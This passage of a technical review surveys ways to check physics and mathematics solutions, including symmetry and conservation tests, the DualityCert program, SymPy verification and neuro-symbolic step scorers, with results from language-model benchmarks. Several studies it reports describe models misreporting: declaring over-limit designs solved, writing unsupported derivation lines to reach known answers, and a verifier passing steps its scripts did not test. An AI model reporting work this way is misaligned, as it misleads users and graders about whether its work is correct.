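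### Symmetries, conservation laws and bounds

A result can also be tested against physical knowledge other than a known limit. A symmetry test makes a swap or other transformation that should either leave the result unchanged or change it in an obvious way. For example, two masses hanging over a pulley accelerate at g(m₁−m₂)/(m₁+m₂), and exchanging the masses must reverse the sign. If a solver mistakenly writes m₁+2m₂ in the denominator, the formula still correctly gives zero for equal masses and g when m₂ vanishes, but exchanging the masses no longer simply reverses the sign. A symmetry test can be more demanding than a limit because it applies for every value of the masses.

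A conservation test substitutes the answer back into the energy balance. With error (c), a solid sphere ends with 78% of its initial energy, and with error (b) it ends with 233%. The test needs no extreme case, but it assumes that energy is conserved and that the ball rolls, so error (e) again goes undetected.

Positivity and bound checks can be applied to a single value. Error (b) makes v² negative for any β above 1. Even for the solid sphere, it gives 4.78 m/s, which exceeds the free-fall speed of 3.70 m/s, the upper limit for any body released from rest on the slope. Error (c) gives 2.76 m/s, which is within the bound, so this check misses it. Wang and colleagues recommend building conservation laws, limit tests and unit checks into the way a model generates a solution.

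But a model that can calculate a limit doesn't always use it to reject an impossible design. Yang and Wang (2026), in *Calculation and rejection diverge in language models tested at known mechanical limits*, gave 12 models engineering problems about loaded beams and spinning disks. Some of the designs were impossible because the load exceeded the beam's collapse load or the speed exceeded the disk's burst speed. Anthropic's Opus 5 and Opus 4.8 and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash rejected 1, 0 and 2 of 20 impossible beams, respectively, although their typical errors were at most 0.014% when they calculated the limits separately. These models accepted 74 impossible beams and disks and gave an answer for each. In 27 of those replies, the model stated that the design was over the limit, or printed a limit below the given load or speed, but still reported the problem as solved.

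Some of this was a modelling disagreement. Most of the impossible beams become possible if one assumes a stronger section at the middle support, and the problems did not specify which section to use. But of the six beams that were impossible under both readings, the same three models rejected only 1, 0 and 1. By contrast, Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6.1-Sol rejected all 70 impossible designs they received.

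On a new set of problems, Yang and Wang asked only whether each design was feasible. Opus 5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash rejected every impossible design, including ones they accepted when asked for a full answer, and did not reject any feasible ones. This is a good reason to run a bound check as a separate step instead of relying on the solver to report a violation.

### Checking claimed dualities between quantum field theories

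In some areas of theoretical physics, consistency checks are the main evidence. A duality is a claim that two theories that look different describe the same physics. Seiberg duality is such a claim about the low-energy behaviour of certain supersymmetric theories, and the original evidence for it was that quantities calculated in both theories agreed, as the duality requires. Yu (2026), in *DUALITY CERT*, turned some of these checks into a program called DualityCert.

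DualityCert takes two theories, each written as a diagram. The nodes are gauge groups SU(N), which describe forces, and the arrows are matter fields. Each field has a number called its R-charge, and a polynomial called the superpotential describes how the fields interact. The program applies four families of tests.

The first compares anomalies, which are quantum effects that can spoil a symmetry. Anomalies involving the gauge groups must cancel within each theory. Anomalies of the remaining symmetries are the same at high and low energies, so they must match between the two theories. One of these, Tr R³, is a sum in which each gauge group SU(N) contributes N² − 1 and each field with d components and R-charge R contributes d(R − 1)³.

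In a standard dual pair, the first theory has three SU(3) groups and nine fields, each with nine components and R = 2/3, so its sum is 24 − 3 = 21. The second has groups SU(6), SU(3) and SU(3), six 18-component fields with R = 1/3, and six nine-component fields with R = 4/3, so its sum is also 51 − 32 + 2 = 21. If one of the 4/3 charges is lowered to 1, the second sum becomes 20⅔ and the claim fails.

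The next family of tests requires every term of the superpotential to have a total R-charge of 2 and to respect the gauge symmetry. In the second theory above, the R-charges in a typical term add up to 1/3 + 1/3 + 4/3 = 2. The central charge, which measures how many degrees of freedom a theory has, must also match. DualityCert computes it as (3/32)(3 Tr R³ − Tr R). The anomaly tests already compare Tr R³ and Tr R, so this test adds nothing once those have passed.

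The last family of tests compares part of the chiral ring, a set of operators that dual theories should share. DualityCert lists products of fields that form closed loops in the diagram, up to a fixed length, and accounts for the relations that the superpotential imposes. Yu calls this a proxy because the length of a loop can change between theories that are dual, so a mismatch could be a false alarm. The program still needs this comparison to catch some errors, because deleting a superpotential term or flipping its sign doesn't change any anomaly or R-charge.

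DualityCert issues a certificate if at least one test passes and none fails. The certificate means only that the program found no inconsistency in what it tested, not that the duality is proven. On a typical valid pair, the program judges 11 of 23 listed conditions and records the other 12 as not judged. It doesn't test for the Witten anomaly, a known inconsistency of some SU(2) theories, and it uses the R-charges it is given instead of deriving the ones that hold at low energy. A theory paired with an exact copy of itself would pass every matching test, so Yu had to ban copying.

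#### Repairing broken claims

Yu used the program to test whether language models could repair broken dualities. Each of the benchmark's 145 claims is a pair that passes with one change made to it: an altered R-charge (52 claims), a resized gauge group (42), a deleted superpotential term (38) or a flipped sign (13). Yu preregistered the analysis before the first model call of the main experiment and ran each model three times under each condition. Yu added MiniMax-M2.5 later under a separate preregistered plan. The following are the shares of claims for which each model produced a certified repair, pooled over the three runs.

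| Condition | DeepSeek-chat | Qwen-plus | MiniMax-M2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One attempt | 8.3% | 6.9% | 11.7% |
| Up to 5 rounds, told only that the repair failed | 16.6% | 14.0% | 23.2% |
| Up to 5 rounds, told which tests failed | 14.7% | 22.8% | 26.0% |
| Up to 5 rounds, test names masked | 14.7% | 16.3% | 26.7% |
| Up to 11 independent attempts | 41.8% | 17.0% | 54.0% |

Retrying helped all three models, but naming the failed tests gave a clear further gain only on Qwen-plus, by 8.7 percentage points over plain retries. Yu also compared two ways to use up to eleven attempts, both stopping at the first success. The first drew independent repairs. The second made a single attempt, then plain retries, then retries that named the failed tests. The second did better by 14.7 points on Qwen-plus but worse by 10.3 on DeepSeek-chat and 9.0 on MiniMax-M2.5.

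Some of the advantage of independent sampling over retries may come from its tolerance for malformed output. An unusable reply ended a run of retries, whereas independent sampling continued to the next attempt. With named failures, 32% to 45% of runs ended in an invalid reply, depending on the model. Success also means only that DualityCert accepted the repair, so a success could still be a false pass. For most claims, the final test examined longer loops than the model had faced during the exchange, which makes it harder to tailor a repair to the test.

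Claims with two changes at once were much harder to repair. In exploratory runs on 120 of them, DeepSeek-chat never repaired more than 7%. Yu suggests building similar programs for other areas, with tests such as unitarity (probabilities must add up to one), causality, and the behaviour of scattering formulas as a particle's energy goes to zero.

### Teaching students to check their answers

Physics teachers have long tried to get students to make these checks themselves. *Evaluation as a Means for Learning Physics* (Warren, 2005) describes activities that teach when, why and how to use strategies such as special cases. It also describes a comparison of two large introductory courses in 2004/5 to test whether the activities work. *Impact of teaching students to use evaluation strategies* (Warren, 2010) reports that activities on units and special cases can greatly improve students' understanding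 of each strategy and significantly affect how well they solve problems.

Without such teaching, students seldom test special cases. For *Surprise! students don't do special-case analysis when unaware of it*, Lenz, Emigh and Gire interviewed eleven introductory students, six of whom had homework instructions that suggested the strategy. According to Hofmann and colleagues, the students hardly used it. Many students may not even recognise a request to check a formula. *Introductory student interpretation of validity checks of expressions* is based on 214 written answers about how to check a formula for the speed of a block on a ramp with friction. Most students seemed to misread the question, and some proposed deriving the formula again.

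Students find it easier to check units than limiting cases. Sikorski, White and Landay (2017), in *Uptake of solution checks by undergraduate physics students*, found that everyone in an advanced electromagnetism course could check answers in several ways, but used units most readily. Hofmann and colleagues also surveyed 31 physicists at one university, who rated limiting cases harder for students than dimensional analysis (0.51 against 0.30 on a scale from 0 to 1).

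The likely reason is that a unit check follows a fixed procedure, while a limit requires choosing a case and knowing what should happen in it. This requirement also makes limits hard to automate, but White, in *Student Learning and Limiting Case Analysis*, considers it an advantage for teaching and argues that limiting cases hold more promise than unit checks for developing problem-solving expertise. Eichenlaub and Redish add that students can use extreme cases throughout a solution, not only at the end, and that a small prompt is sometimes enough to get them started.

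## Checking algebra with a computer algebra system

An algebra check tests whether a new equation follows from the earlier lines of the derivation, so unlike a limiting-case check, it doesn't need a known result. For formulas as simple as those in the rolling-ball derivation, a computer algebra system can do this almost instantly. The check catches error (c), the 1+2β in line 4, even though the line has the right dimensions and gives the right speed at both extremes of β.

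### Subtracting and simplifying

Two expressions are symbolically equivalent if they are equal for every allowed value of their variables, even if they look different. To test this, a program subtracts one from the other and simplifies the difference. If the result is 0, they are equivalent. For example, subtracting √6P/18 from P/(3√6) gives 0, so this test would have accepted the rope tension that a grader wrongly rejected in the audit by Ansari and colleagues.

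Equations take slightly more work to check. The two sides of mgh = ½mv²(1+β) are equal only at particular speeds, so subtracting one from the other doesn't give 0 even when the line is correct. Instead, the program makes the substitutions that the other lines allow in one side of the earlier equation and compares the result with the same side of the new equation. In the rolling-ball derivation, the left side is mgh in both line 1 and line 4, so only the right side needs checking.

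1. Line 1 has ½mv² + ½Iω². Replacing ω with v/R and I with βmR² gives ½mv² + ½(βmR²)(v/R)².
2. The radius cancels, which leaves ½mv² + ½βmv².
3. Subtracting the right side of line 4, ½mv²(1+β), gives 0, so the line passes.
4. With error (c), the program subtracts ½mv²(1+2β) instead and gets −½βmv², so the line fails.

The remainder is a useful clue. Apart from its sign, it is the energy of turning, which the solver has counted twice.

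Error (b) leaves βmv², so it fails as well. Error (a) is in line 1, which does not come from an earlier equation, so the program has nothing to compare it with. If the solver carries ½mv through the rest of the derivation, every later line passes. Errors (d) and (e) pass too, because their algebra is correct.

Language models make mistakes that this test would catch. *Theoretical Physics Benchmark (TPBench)* (Chung, Gao and colleagues, 2025) introduces 57 problems, ranging from undergraduate exercises to steps that could appear in a research paper, and describes how models fail on them. In one solution, GPT-4o rewrote iω(σ−iω) as ω(σ+iω), losing a factor of i. The two expressions differ by ω(ω−σ)(1−i), which is zero only if ω = 0 or ω = σ.

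### Testing with numbers

A program can also compare lines by putting numbers into them. With g = 9.8, h = 0.7 and β = 0.4, the first three lines give gh = 6.86 and v² = 9.8. The right side of line 4, divided by m, is ½ × 9.8 × 1.4 = 6.86, which matches gh, so the line passes. With error (c) it is ½ × 9.8 × 1.8 = 8.82, so the line fails.

One clear mismatch shows that a line is wrong, but a match is weaker evidence because a wrong formula can agree with the right one at particular points. For instance, error (c) makes no difference at β = 0. Choosing the values at random makes such coincidences unlikely. By the Schwartz–Zippel lemma, if each variable has N equally likely values, two different polynomials of degree at most d agree at a random point with probability at most d/N. For degree 10 and a million values, this bound is one in 100,000.

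### Naming the rule

Some correct steps are awkward to test by subtraction. The period T of an oscillation and its frequency f satisfy T = 1/f, and a solver may rewrite this as fT = 1. Both sides have changed, so subtracting T from fT doesn't give 0. To check the step, the program must account for the multiplication by f.

Physics Derivation Graph's *a single step fully verified using SymPy and Lean* (2025) works through this example. The project treats each step as a named rule (here "multiply both sides by") applied to a given quantity (here f). A short SymPy function multiplies each side of the old equation by f and subtracts the corresponding side of the new one. Both differences, T·f − fT and (1/f)·f − 1, are 0, so the function returns "valid". The same function works for any equation and any multiplier, so a library needs only one function per rule.

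The drawback is that someone has to label every step with the rule it uses. A language model may not name its rules, and may apply several in one line. A valid step can also be useless. For example, multiplying both sides of an equation by 0 follows the rule but gives 0 = 0.

### When the software cannot decide

In 1968 Daniel Richardson proved that no algorithm can always determine whether an expression is zero. His theorem covers expressions in one variable x that combine rational numbers, π, ln 2, exponentials, sines and absolute values. Because sin πx is zero exactly when x is a whole number, Richardson could turn certain equations about whole numbers into expressions that are zero everywhere exactly when the equation has no solution. Mathematicians already knew that no algorithm can determine, for every such equation, whether it has a solution.

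Despite the theorem, a program can always check polynomials and ratios of polynomials, because expanding them leads to a standard form. The algebra of the rolling ball is of this kind. For other expressions, SymPy applies a collection of rewriting rules until they stop helping, then returns what is left. A nonzero result can therefore mean either that the step is wrong or that SymPy missed a simplification. For example, √(5+2√6) − √2 − √3 is zero, but showing this requires recognizing that 5+2√6 is the square of √2+√3.

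It makes sense to evaluate an unexplained remainder numerically. If it is clearly different from zero at some point, the step is wrong. If it is zero to 50 digits at 20 random points, the step is almost certainly right, though this is not a proof. High precision matters because some expressions are very nearly equal. For example, e^(π√163) differs from the whole number 262,537,412,640,768,744 by less than a trillionth, too small a difference for double-precision arithmetic to detect.

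An algebra checker needs a third verdict, "undecided", besides pass and fail. If it counts every difference it cannot simplify to zero as a failure, it will raise false alarms, most often in the harder mathematics where a check would be most useful.

### Roots, branches and division by zero

Simplification often depends on facts that a physicist takes for granted. By default, a SymPy symbol can be any complex number, so SymPy will not replace √(v²) with v. If v is −3, √(v²) is 3. Declaring v positive fixes this for the speed of the ball. But a pendulum's velocity changes sign twice in each swing, so declaring it positive would be wrong and could let a sign error through.

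Some integrals also need an assumption to have a value. Chung and colleagues quote a solution in which o3-mini, an OpenAI reasoning model, integrated ηe^(iKη) from minus infinity to 0 and got −1/K² instead of 1/K². The integral doesn't converge for real K, so physicists give K a tiny negative imaginary part. A computer algebra system needs the same assumption to catch the wrong sign.

Solving an equation with an inverse function can miss solutions. A ball thrown at speed v₀ and launch angle θ lands a distance d away on level ground if sin 2θ = gd/v₀². If the right side is ½, the angle can be 15° or 75°, but the inverse sine gives only 15°. Substituting 15° back into the equation confirms that it is a solution but doesn't reveal the other one. Yin (2026), in *Grading the Graders*, describes a mathematics problem in which an incomplete answer passed this kind of check. A model answered a =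 2, but the full answer was a = 0 or a = 2. Solving the equation again by machine and comparing the complete sets of solutions revealed the missing one.

Division by zero can also go unnoticed, because a computer algebra system normally simplifies (a−b)/(a−b) to 1 without a warning. Dividing by a quantity that may be zero can lose a solution. For example, a ball thrown straight up is at its starting height when v₀t − ½gt² = 0. Dividing by t gives t = 2v₀/g, the time when it comes back down, but removes the solution t = 0. This is harmless here because the launch time is already known, but the same step can also produce a false result. If a = b ≠ 0, then (a+b)(a−b) = b(a−b), because both sides are zero. Cancelling a−b leaves a+b = b, and dividing by b gives 2 = 1.

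The example with T = 1/f has the same gap, because SymPy returned "valid" without any condition on f. Physics Derivation Graph also proves the step in Lean, where the proof needs the explicit assumption that f is not zero. A SymPy checker could keep a similar list of assumptions, adding the condition that the divisor is not zero whenever a step divides, and then test whether that condition follows from the problem statement.

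### Translating the solution

Language models usually write equations in LaTeX, a typesetting language that mostly records how a formula looks. In LaTeX, f(x+1) might mean a function of x+1 or f times x+1. Some letters also have fixed meanings in SymPy, where I is the square root of −1 and E is the number 2.718…, so a careless translation of line 1 makes the ball's rotational energy imaginary.

The meaning of a letter can also change partway through a derivation. Physics Derivation Graph (2020) proposes giving every symbol a numerical identifier, so a program can check whether the a in one line is the same quantity as the a in the next. The letter c could be a constant in one part of a derivation and a variable in another, but not both within a single step.

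A language model can do the translating, but the algebra check then depends on the model copying formulas correctly. Zhou and Zhang (2025), in *Step-Wise Formal Verification for LLM-Based Mathematical Problem Solving*, print an example where this goes wrong. The claim to check is that x² is less than y whenever f = 3ˣx² − 3ˣy − 3ˣ + x² − y − 1 is negative. The function factors into (3ˣ+1)(x²−y−1), but the printed output of the algebra tool has x²−y+1 in the second bracket, with the wrong sign on the 1. A logic solver correctly confirms that x² is less than y whenever x²−y+1 is negative, so the system accepts the original claim. That claim is false, because at x = 0 and y = 0, f is −2 but x² equals y. The sign may have changed when the system ran or when someone prepared the figure.

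### Asking models to check themselves

In *TPBench* (February 2025), Chung and colleagues told models to break their calculations into small steps and to write and run Python code, mainly using SymPy, to verify each one. This caught mistakes on a few easy problems, but more often it disrupted the reasoning and made the results worse. On complicated problems, the models struggled to find steps that SymPy could check. The paper gives no scores for this experiment, so the size of the harm is unknown.

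A narrower request worked better. One problem includes a step that asks for the largest real term of a complicated expression when k is small. The real terms in k² cancel, so the answer is proportional to k⁴. OpenAI's o1 and o3-mini mostly assumed it was proportional to k² and didn't expand far enough. When the prompt told models to evaluate the expression with SymPy, they could write code that gave the right answer. The models apparently had more trouble deciding what to check and fitting the checks into a long solution than writing the code.

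### A separate agent that checks each step

The same eight researchers then tested a procedure that leaves the solver alone and uses SymPy to choose among its finished solutions (Gao, Li and colleagues, *Test-time Scaling Techniques in Theoretical Physics*, June 2025).

1. A model solves the problem 50 times and writes each final answer as a Python function.
2. A program runs the functions on five test inputs and keeps one solution for each distinct set of outputs.
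3. An agent running on the same model divides each remaining solution into steps. It writes a SymPy script for each calculation, runs the script and compares the output with the solution. After going through all the steps, it gives the whole solution a score of 0 or 1.
4. The agent repeats this ten times for each solution, and the solution with the best average wins. If several are close to the top, the model compares them in pairs.

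The agent found about eight steps in a typical solution and wrote a SymPy script for 83% of those steps. On 31% of the problems it needed pairwise comparison, which Gao and colleagues describe as having near-random success.

The table compares the SymPy verifier with a majority vote, which takes the most common of the 50 answers, and with a perfect selector, which succeeds whenever at least one of the 50 is right. Level 5 is research level and level 3 is easy graduate work.

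| Model and level | Problems | One attempt | Majority vote | SymPy verifier | Perfect selector |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, level 5 | 11 | 29.3% | 36.4% | 54.5% | 63.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, level 4 | 14 | 63.3% | 78.6% | 71.4% | 85.7% |
| o4-mini-high, level 5 | 11 | 21.1% | 27.3% | 36.4% | 54.5% |
| o4-mini-high, level 4 | 14 | 53.0% | 71.4% | 71.4% | 78.6% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash, level 5 | 11 | 1.5% | 9.1% | 9.1% | 18.2% |
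| Gemini 2.0 Flash, level 4 | 14 | 13.1% | 35.7% | 57.1% | 85.7% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash, level 3 | 11 | 52.5% | 72.7% | 81.8% | 90.9% |

The most striking result is in the first row, where the verifier recovered most of what a perfect selector could achieve. But that row has only 11 problems, so the scores of 54.5% and 36.4% represent six problems and four, a difference that could easily be luck. On level 4, the same model solved 11 problems with a majority vote and 10 with the verifier. Over all seven rows, the verifier leads by 48 to 42 out of 86, which is encouraging, but the rows reuse the same 36 problems. Gao and colleagues explain that limited computing power and a daily cap on calls to Gemini prevented a larger test.

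The loss on level 4 may occur because the procedure keeps only one copy of each distinct answer and discards the number of attempts that agreed on it. That number is good evidence when a model is usually right. A selector could use both the votes and the SymPy scores, but Gao and colleagues did not report such a combination.

#### Was it SymPy or the second reading?

The agent also reads every step and judges the logic, so some of the improvement may not come from SymPy. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that both SymPy and the agent's own judgment contribute. They also tested a simpler verifier, which asks the model ten times whether a whole solution is correct, and it solved only three of the 11 hardest problems with Gemini 2.5 Pro. The SymPy agent differs from this verifier in two ways: it works step by step, and it runs code. They did not test an agent that works step by step without SymPy.

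Zhou and Zhang came closer to this comparison, though only in mathematics. They had the language model DeepSeek-V3 criticise solutions step by step, either on its own or in a system that also used SymPy and the logic checker Z3. On solutions that DeepSeek-V3 had written, the model alone was right about whether a solution contained an error 89.5% of the time, and the full system was right 95.7% of the time. On solutions from three other models, the gain was between 2.6 and 5.0 percentage points. The full system also rewrote each solution in a more formal language before checking it, so SymPy and Z3 may not account for all of the gain.

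A critic that approved every solution would also have scored about 89.5%, because DeepSeek-V3 answered 89.5% of the problems correctly. Better judgement also hardly improved selection. When picking one of eight DeepSeek-V3 solutions, the plain critic chose a correct one 90.3% of the time and the full system 90.5%. For the other three models, the gain was between 0.7 and 1.9 percentage points.

SymPy may help less on problems with less algebra. Gao and colleagues also tried 20 hard questions from AIME, an American mathematics competition. With Gemini 2.5 Pro, the SymPy verifier and the majority vote both scored 80%.

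#### What the scripts tested

Gao and colleagues describe one clear case in which SymPy caught an error. A solution to a cosmology problem needed the integral of XP(X) above a cut-off ν, where P is a bell curve of width σ. The solver gave σ²/√(2π) times an exponential, but SymPy gave σ/√(2π) times the same exponential, so the solver had an extra factor of σ. An ordinary dimensional check would have missed this because X is a relative change in density, which makes both X and σ dimensionless.

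The agent found a similar mistake in the next integral and rejected the solution. It marked two later steps that used the wrong integrals as "algebraically consistent". An algebra check tests each step against the line it came from, so a step that follows correctly from a wrong line passes. OpenAI's labellers stopped at the first error, so they didn't have to decide what to do with such steps.

The agent's check, however, missed an error in the last step of the same solution. The solver's final formula, as printed, contains the function erfc, but the preceding line leads to erf, a different function. The agent's script used erf, so it tested a corrected version of the step, and the agent passed the step.

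In a second cosmology problem, the size of the universe follows one formula up to a certain time and another afterwards. The solver mistakenly used the formula for earlier times to locate a point at a later time. The agent confirmed the algebra and passed the step, but its script for that step contained no code to run, only reasoning in comments.

The agent then rejected the solution because it said a later line was missing a factor. But when worked through by hand, the printed script for that line gives the solver's formula, without that factor. The solution was wrong, so rejecting it was correct, but the script didn't support the stated reason. Using SymPy is therefore not enough to make a verdict reliable. The script has to test the line that the solver wrote, and a program, not the language model, should compare the output with that line.

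#### Which operations SymPy could verify

Gao and colleagues summarise the agent's reach by type of mathematics.

| Operation | Could the agent verify it? |
|---|---|
| Algebra with polynomials and their ratios | Yes |
| Standard differentiation and integration | Yes |
| Residues at poles (a method for complex integrals) | Yes |
| Approximations and limits | Partially |
| General tensor calculations in general relativity | No |
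| Advanced path integrals in quantum field theory | No |

SymPy can confirm the expansion behind an approximation such as the small-β formula for the rolling ball, but not that β is small. The last two rows matter most to theorists, because general relativity is written in tensors and much of particle physics uses path integrals. The agent sometimes penalised correct steps of these kinds because it could not verify them, a false alarm that an "undecided" verdict would prevent.

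Chung and colleagues had faced a similar problem with final answers. A program can compare two ordinary formulas by evaluating both on the same inputs, but two correct tensor expressions may look different because of symmetries, and two correct descriptions of a spacetime may use different coordinates. *TPBench* therefore includes only problems whose final answer is an ordinary formula. Tensors and integrals still appear in the solutions, so a program that checks each step has to handle them.

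### A checker that lowered the score

A system with a well-tested SymPy checker can still do worse than one without it. In a later experiment, Yin built an agent that splits a mathematics problem into parts, solves each part, verifies the results with SymPy and combines them. The checker passed all 42 of its own tests, but the full agent solved only 16, 15 and 13 of 20 problems in three runs. The same type of language model without these added steps solved all 20 in every run.

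Most of the failures came from the checker's input. The language model sometimes split a problem into the wrong parts, so SymPy correctly verified an answer to the wrong question. The model could also change a correct result while combining the parts, after the checks on individual steps. Yin added a check on the final answer, which caught a change from the interval [0, 1] to [−1, 1]. In another case the checker caught a wrong discriminant, 16m+12 instead of 8m−4, and the model corrected it in one attempt.

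The score was already perfect without the checker, so the checker could not raise accuracy, only lower it. The problems were in mathematics rather than physics, all the runs used models from one family, and another team might have built a better agent. The experiment is evidence against this design on easy problems, but it doesn't show that SymPy is useless on hard ones.

Self-checking in *TPBench* and in Yin's agent changed how the model solved the problem and made the results worse in both cases. The agent in Gao and colleagues' study checked only complete solutions, so a bad check could only make it choose a bad one. Three small studies can't establish a general rule, but these suggest that checking a finished solution works better than interrupting one in progress.

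### Grading answers in quantum field theory

By October 2026, strong models needed less help with the algebra, and SymPy was also serving as a first-stage grader. *LLMs Can Tackle High Energy Theoretical Physics, yet Gaps Remain* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested 39 models on 75 graduate- to research-level problems in quantum field theory. A SymPy program compared each final answer with the reference and marked it correct if it confirmed that the two were equivalent. If the program found a mismatch or couldn't decide, Anthropic's Opus 5 compared the answer with the reference solution and decided.

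This order suits the software because a difference of 0 is strong evidence that two expressions are equivalent, while a remainder may only reflect a missed simplification or a different convention. Many cases needed the second stage.

| Model | Answers that SymPy confirmed | Final accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1-Sol | 68.0% | 100.0% |
| Opus 5.5 | 72.0% | 98.7% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 85.3% | 98.7% |
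| Opus 4.6 | 73.3% | 85.3% |

SymPy failed to confirm 24 of GPT-6.1-Sol's 75 correct answers. The older Opus 4.6 would have ranked above GPT-6.1-Sol if SymPy had been the only check. Some problems allow equivalent answers in different conventions, and a correct formula may be written in a form that SymPy can't compare.

The grading therefore depends on the language model. Three experts in quantum field theory reviewed a sample of 60 responses, and Opus 5 agreed with them about correctness in 98% of cases. GPT-4o did much worse as a grader in a study by Chung and colleagues in early 2025. Nearly a fifth of the solutions to which it gave its top grade had wrong final answers, which it often missed because it couldn't tell whether two complicated expressions were equal.

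Algebra checks would catch only some of the remaining errors. When Liu and colleagues had Opus 5 classify the wrong answers, calculation errors made up 21.6% of those from the higher-scoring half of the models and 18.6% of those from the rest. Other failures included using the wrong physics, replacing the question's convention with a more familiar one, and not giving the answer in the required form.

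A step check could also find invalid algebra behind correct answers. In one problem, Opus 4.6 had to derive the central charge c of a theory with a parameter λ. It derived an expression for c/2 that simplifies to 1 for every λ. On the next line it wrote c/2 = −6λ²+6λ−1, with a remark about careful sign tracking and agreement with published references. The final answer was correct, so it passed the grading. Subtracting the two expressions would have shown that they were not equal.

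Opus 5 judged that, on average across the 39 models, 7.2% of correct answers did not follow from the reasoning shown. The rate was roughly 20% to 40% for Meta's Llama models and close to zero for several of the strongest models. These figures are less certain than the accuracy scores, because Opus 5 agreed with the experts on this question in only 73% of the sampled responses. Liu and colleagues used SymPy only on final answers, so they don't report how many of these gaps between reasoning and answer an algebra check would have found.

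## Symbolic checks as a filter before a learned step scorer

A solution can pass every unit and algebra check and still use the wrong law, or put the wrong quantity into the right one. One response is to let a program check what it can and train a neural network to judge the rest. Zi, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Neuro-symbolic PRM*, built a system of this kind. (PRM stands for process reward model.)

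This approach separates symbolic validity from semantic groundedness. A step is symbolically valid if it runs as a calculation, its numbers agree and its units match. It is semantically grounded if it applies the right principle to the right variables. A program discards the steps that are not valid, and a neural network then scores the rest for groundedness.

*Reason, Reward, Refine* (2026) sorts physics mistakes into misread problems, misapplied concepts and calculation slips. The filter is suited to calculation slips, but it can miss the other two kinds because they can produce valid steps. In the rolling-ball derivation, for example, error (d) uses the wrong sphere's β and error (e) applies the rolling formula to a frictionless slope. Both are valid but ungrounded.

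### Steps that a program can run

Translating LaTeX into SymPy caused trouble for earlier checkers. Zi and colleagues avoid most of it by having the solver write each step as a record with three parts:

- an operation from a fixed library
- its inputs, which must point to quantities given in the problem or calculated earlier
- its outputs, each with a name, a number and a unit

The library has 128 calculations, such as kinetic energy and the ideal gas law, and 15 logical moves, such as substituting one equation into another. For a 2 kg object moving at 3 m/s, a step might contain the kinetic-energy operation, references to the mass and the speed, and a reported result of 9 J.

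The checker then runs the operation itself. If it calculates a number x and the solver reported x̂, the step is valid when the inputs have the right types and

|x − x̂| / max(|x|, ε) < ε, and unit(x) ≡ unit(x̂),

where ε is 10⁻⁵ and ≡ means that the units are equivalent. If an operation has several outputs, such as the two roots of a quadratic, each of them must pass.

The unit comparison uses Pint, a free Python library. According to Pint's *Developer reference*, the library stores a dimension as a set of exponents (for a speed, 1 for length and −1 for time). The comparison therefore accepts kg·m²/s² in place of joules.

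This arrangement avoids the problem in *VerityMath*, where language models wrote their own unit tests and often got them wrong. But the formula can make the checker reject a correct step because of rounding. The speed of the solid sphere is √9.8 = 3.130495 m/s, so a solver who reports 3.13 is off by about 1.6 parts in 10,000 and fails the check. The solver has to carry about six figures to be safe.

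The formula hardly checks very small numbers. A photon of green light with a wavelength of 500 nm has an energy of 4.0 × 10⁻¹⁹ J. If the solver reports twice that, the step still passes, because the error is divided by 10⁻⁵ instead of by the energy, giving about 4 × 10⁻¹⁴. Any error smaller than 10⁻¹⁰ passes when the true value is below 10⁻⁵, which is the case for many atomic physics calculations in SI units. Working in electronvolts would avoid the problem in this example. The program may also not follow the printed formula exactly.

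The filter also depends on the list of given quantities, which a small language model, Llama-3-8B-Instruct, extracts from the problem. In validation, the model captured all of them in 95.2% of cases. In the rest, the solver starts from an incomplete or incorrect list, and the filter cannot detect the error.

Pint can't distinguish quantities that share a unit. *Usage*, the guide to encomp, an engineering library built on Pint, warns that neither library separates absolute pressure from gauge pressure, which is measured relative to the atmosphere. A tyre at 2 bar gauge pressure is at about 3 bar absolute, so putting 2 bar into the ideal gas law underestimates the amount of air by about a third, but the step still passes the unit check.

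Zi and colleagues report that the library covers 94.2% of the steps in their benchmark solutions. The solver writes the rest, such as "Explain why friction is negligible", as ordinary text, which skips the filter. For these steps, the checker returns "unverified", the third verdict that the SymPy agent lacked, and the network's score determines whether they are accepted. This is better than rejecting them, but the physical justification gets no symbolic check.

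The checker abstained on 4.2% of operations in algebra and calculus problems and 38.5% in geometry problems. Extending the library to improve coverage takes work, and V, Rathee and Anand (2025), in *Trust but Verify! A Survey on Verification Design for Test-time Scaling*, consider rule-based checking hard to scale because comprehensive rules take so long to write.

### Making wrong steps that pass

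Much of what a scorer learns from ordinary mistakes may be how to spot bad arithmetic, which the filter already removes. Zi and colleagues therefore created wrong steps that pass the filter for the scorer to learn from, using a method they call counterfactual symbolic perturbation.

1. A solver writes solutions in the structured format to mathematics problems from PRM800K, and the researchers drop those with wrong final answers.
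2. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reads the remaining solutions and checks that each step is correct.
3. For each correct step, GPT-5.2 proposes either a different formula from the same area or a different variable with the same unit. Its instructions forbid it to calculate the new result.
4. A program runs the altered step and fills in the new number and unit, so everything balances.

Suppose a car brakes steadily from 20 m/s to 10 m/s in 5 seconds. How far does it travel in that time? Its acceleration is (10 − 20)/5 = −2 m/s², and the distance is v₀t + ½at², where v₀ is the initial speed.

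| Step | Calculation | Reported distance | Filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 20 × 5 − ½ × 2 × 5² | 75 m | passes |
| Final speed in place of initial speed | 10 × 5 − ½ × 2 × 5² | 25 m | passes |
| Formula for constant speed | 20 × 5 | 100 m | passes |
| Final speed in place of initial speed, old result kept | 10 × 5 − ½ × 2 × 5² | 75 m | fails |

The last row shows why the program has to recalculate. If the solver's record still listed 75 m after the swap, the filter would catch the mismatch and the scorer would not need to learn to detect it.

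The process produced 140,000 correct steps and 140,000 altered ones. The scorer, which starts from the 7-billion-parameter model Qwen2.5-Math-7B, gives each step a number between 0 and 1. Its training penalty for a pair is

max(0, 0.5 − (score of the correct step − score of the altered step)).

If the 75 m step scores 0.8 and the 25 m step scores 0.6, the penalty is 0.3. The penalty falls to zero once the gap between the two scores reaches 0.5.

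The program guarantees that an altered step is valid, but not that it is wrong. In the worked example that Zi and colleagues print, the problem asks for the kinetic energy of the 2 kg object, and the altered step calculates its momentum, 6 kg·m/s. This value is correct and, although it doesn't answer the question, could be a useful intermediate result in a longer problem. The example is also easier than it needs to be, because comparing the step's unit with that of kinetic energy would expose the altered step without a neural network.

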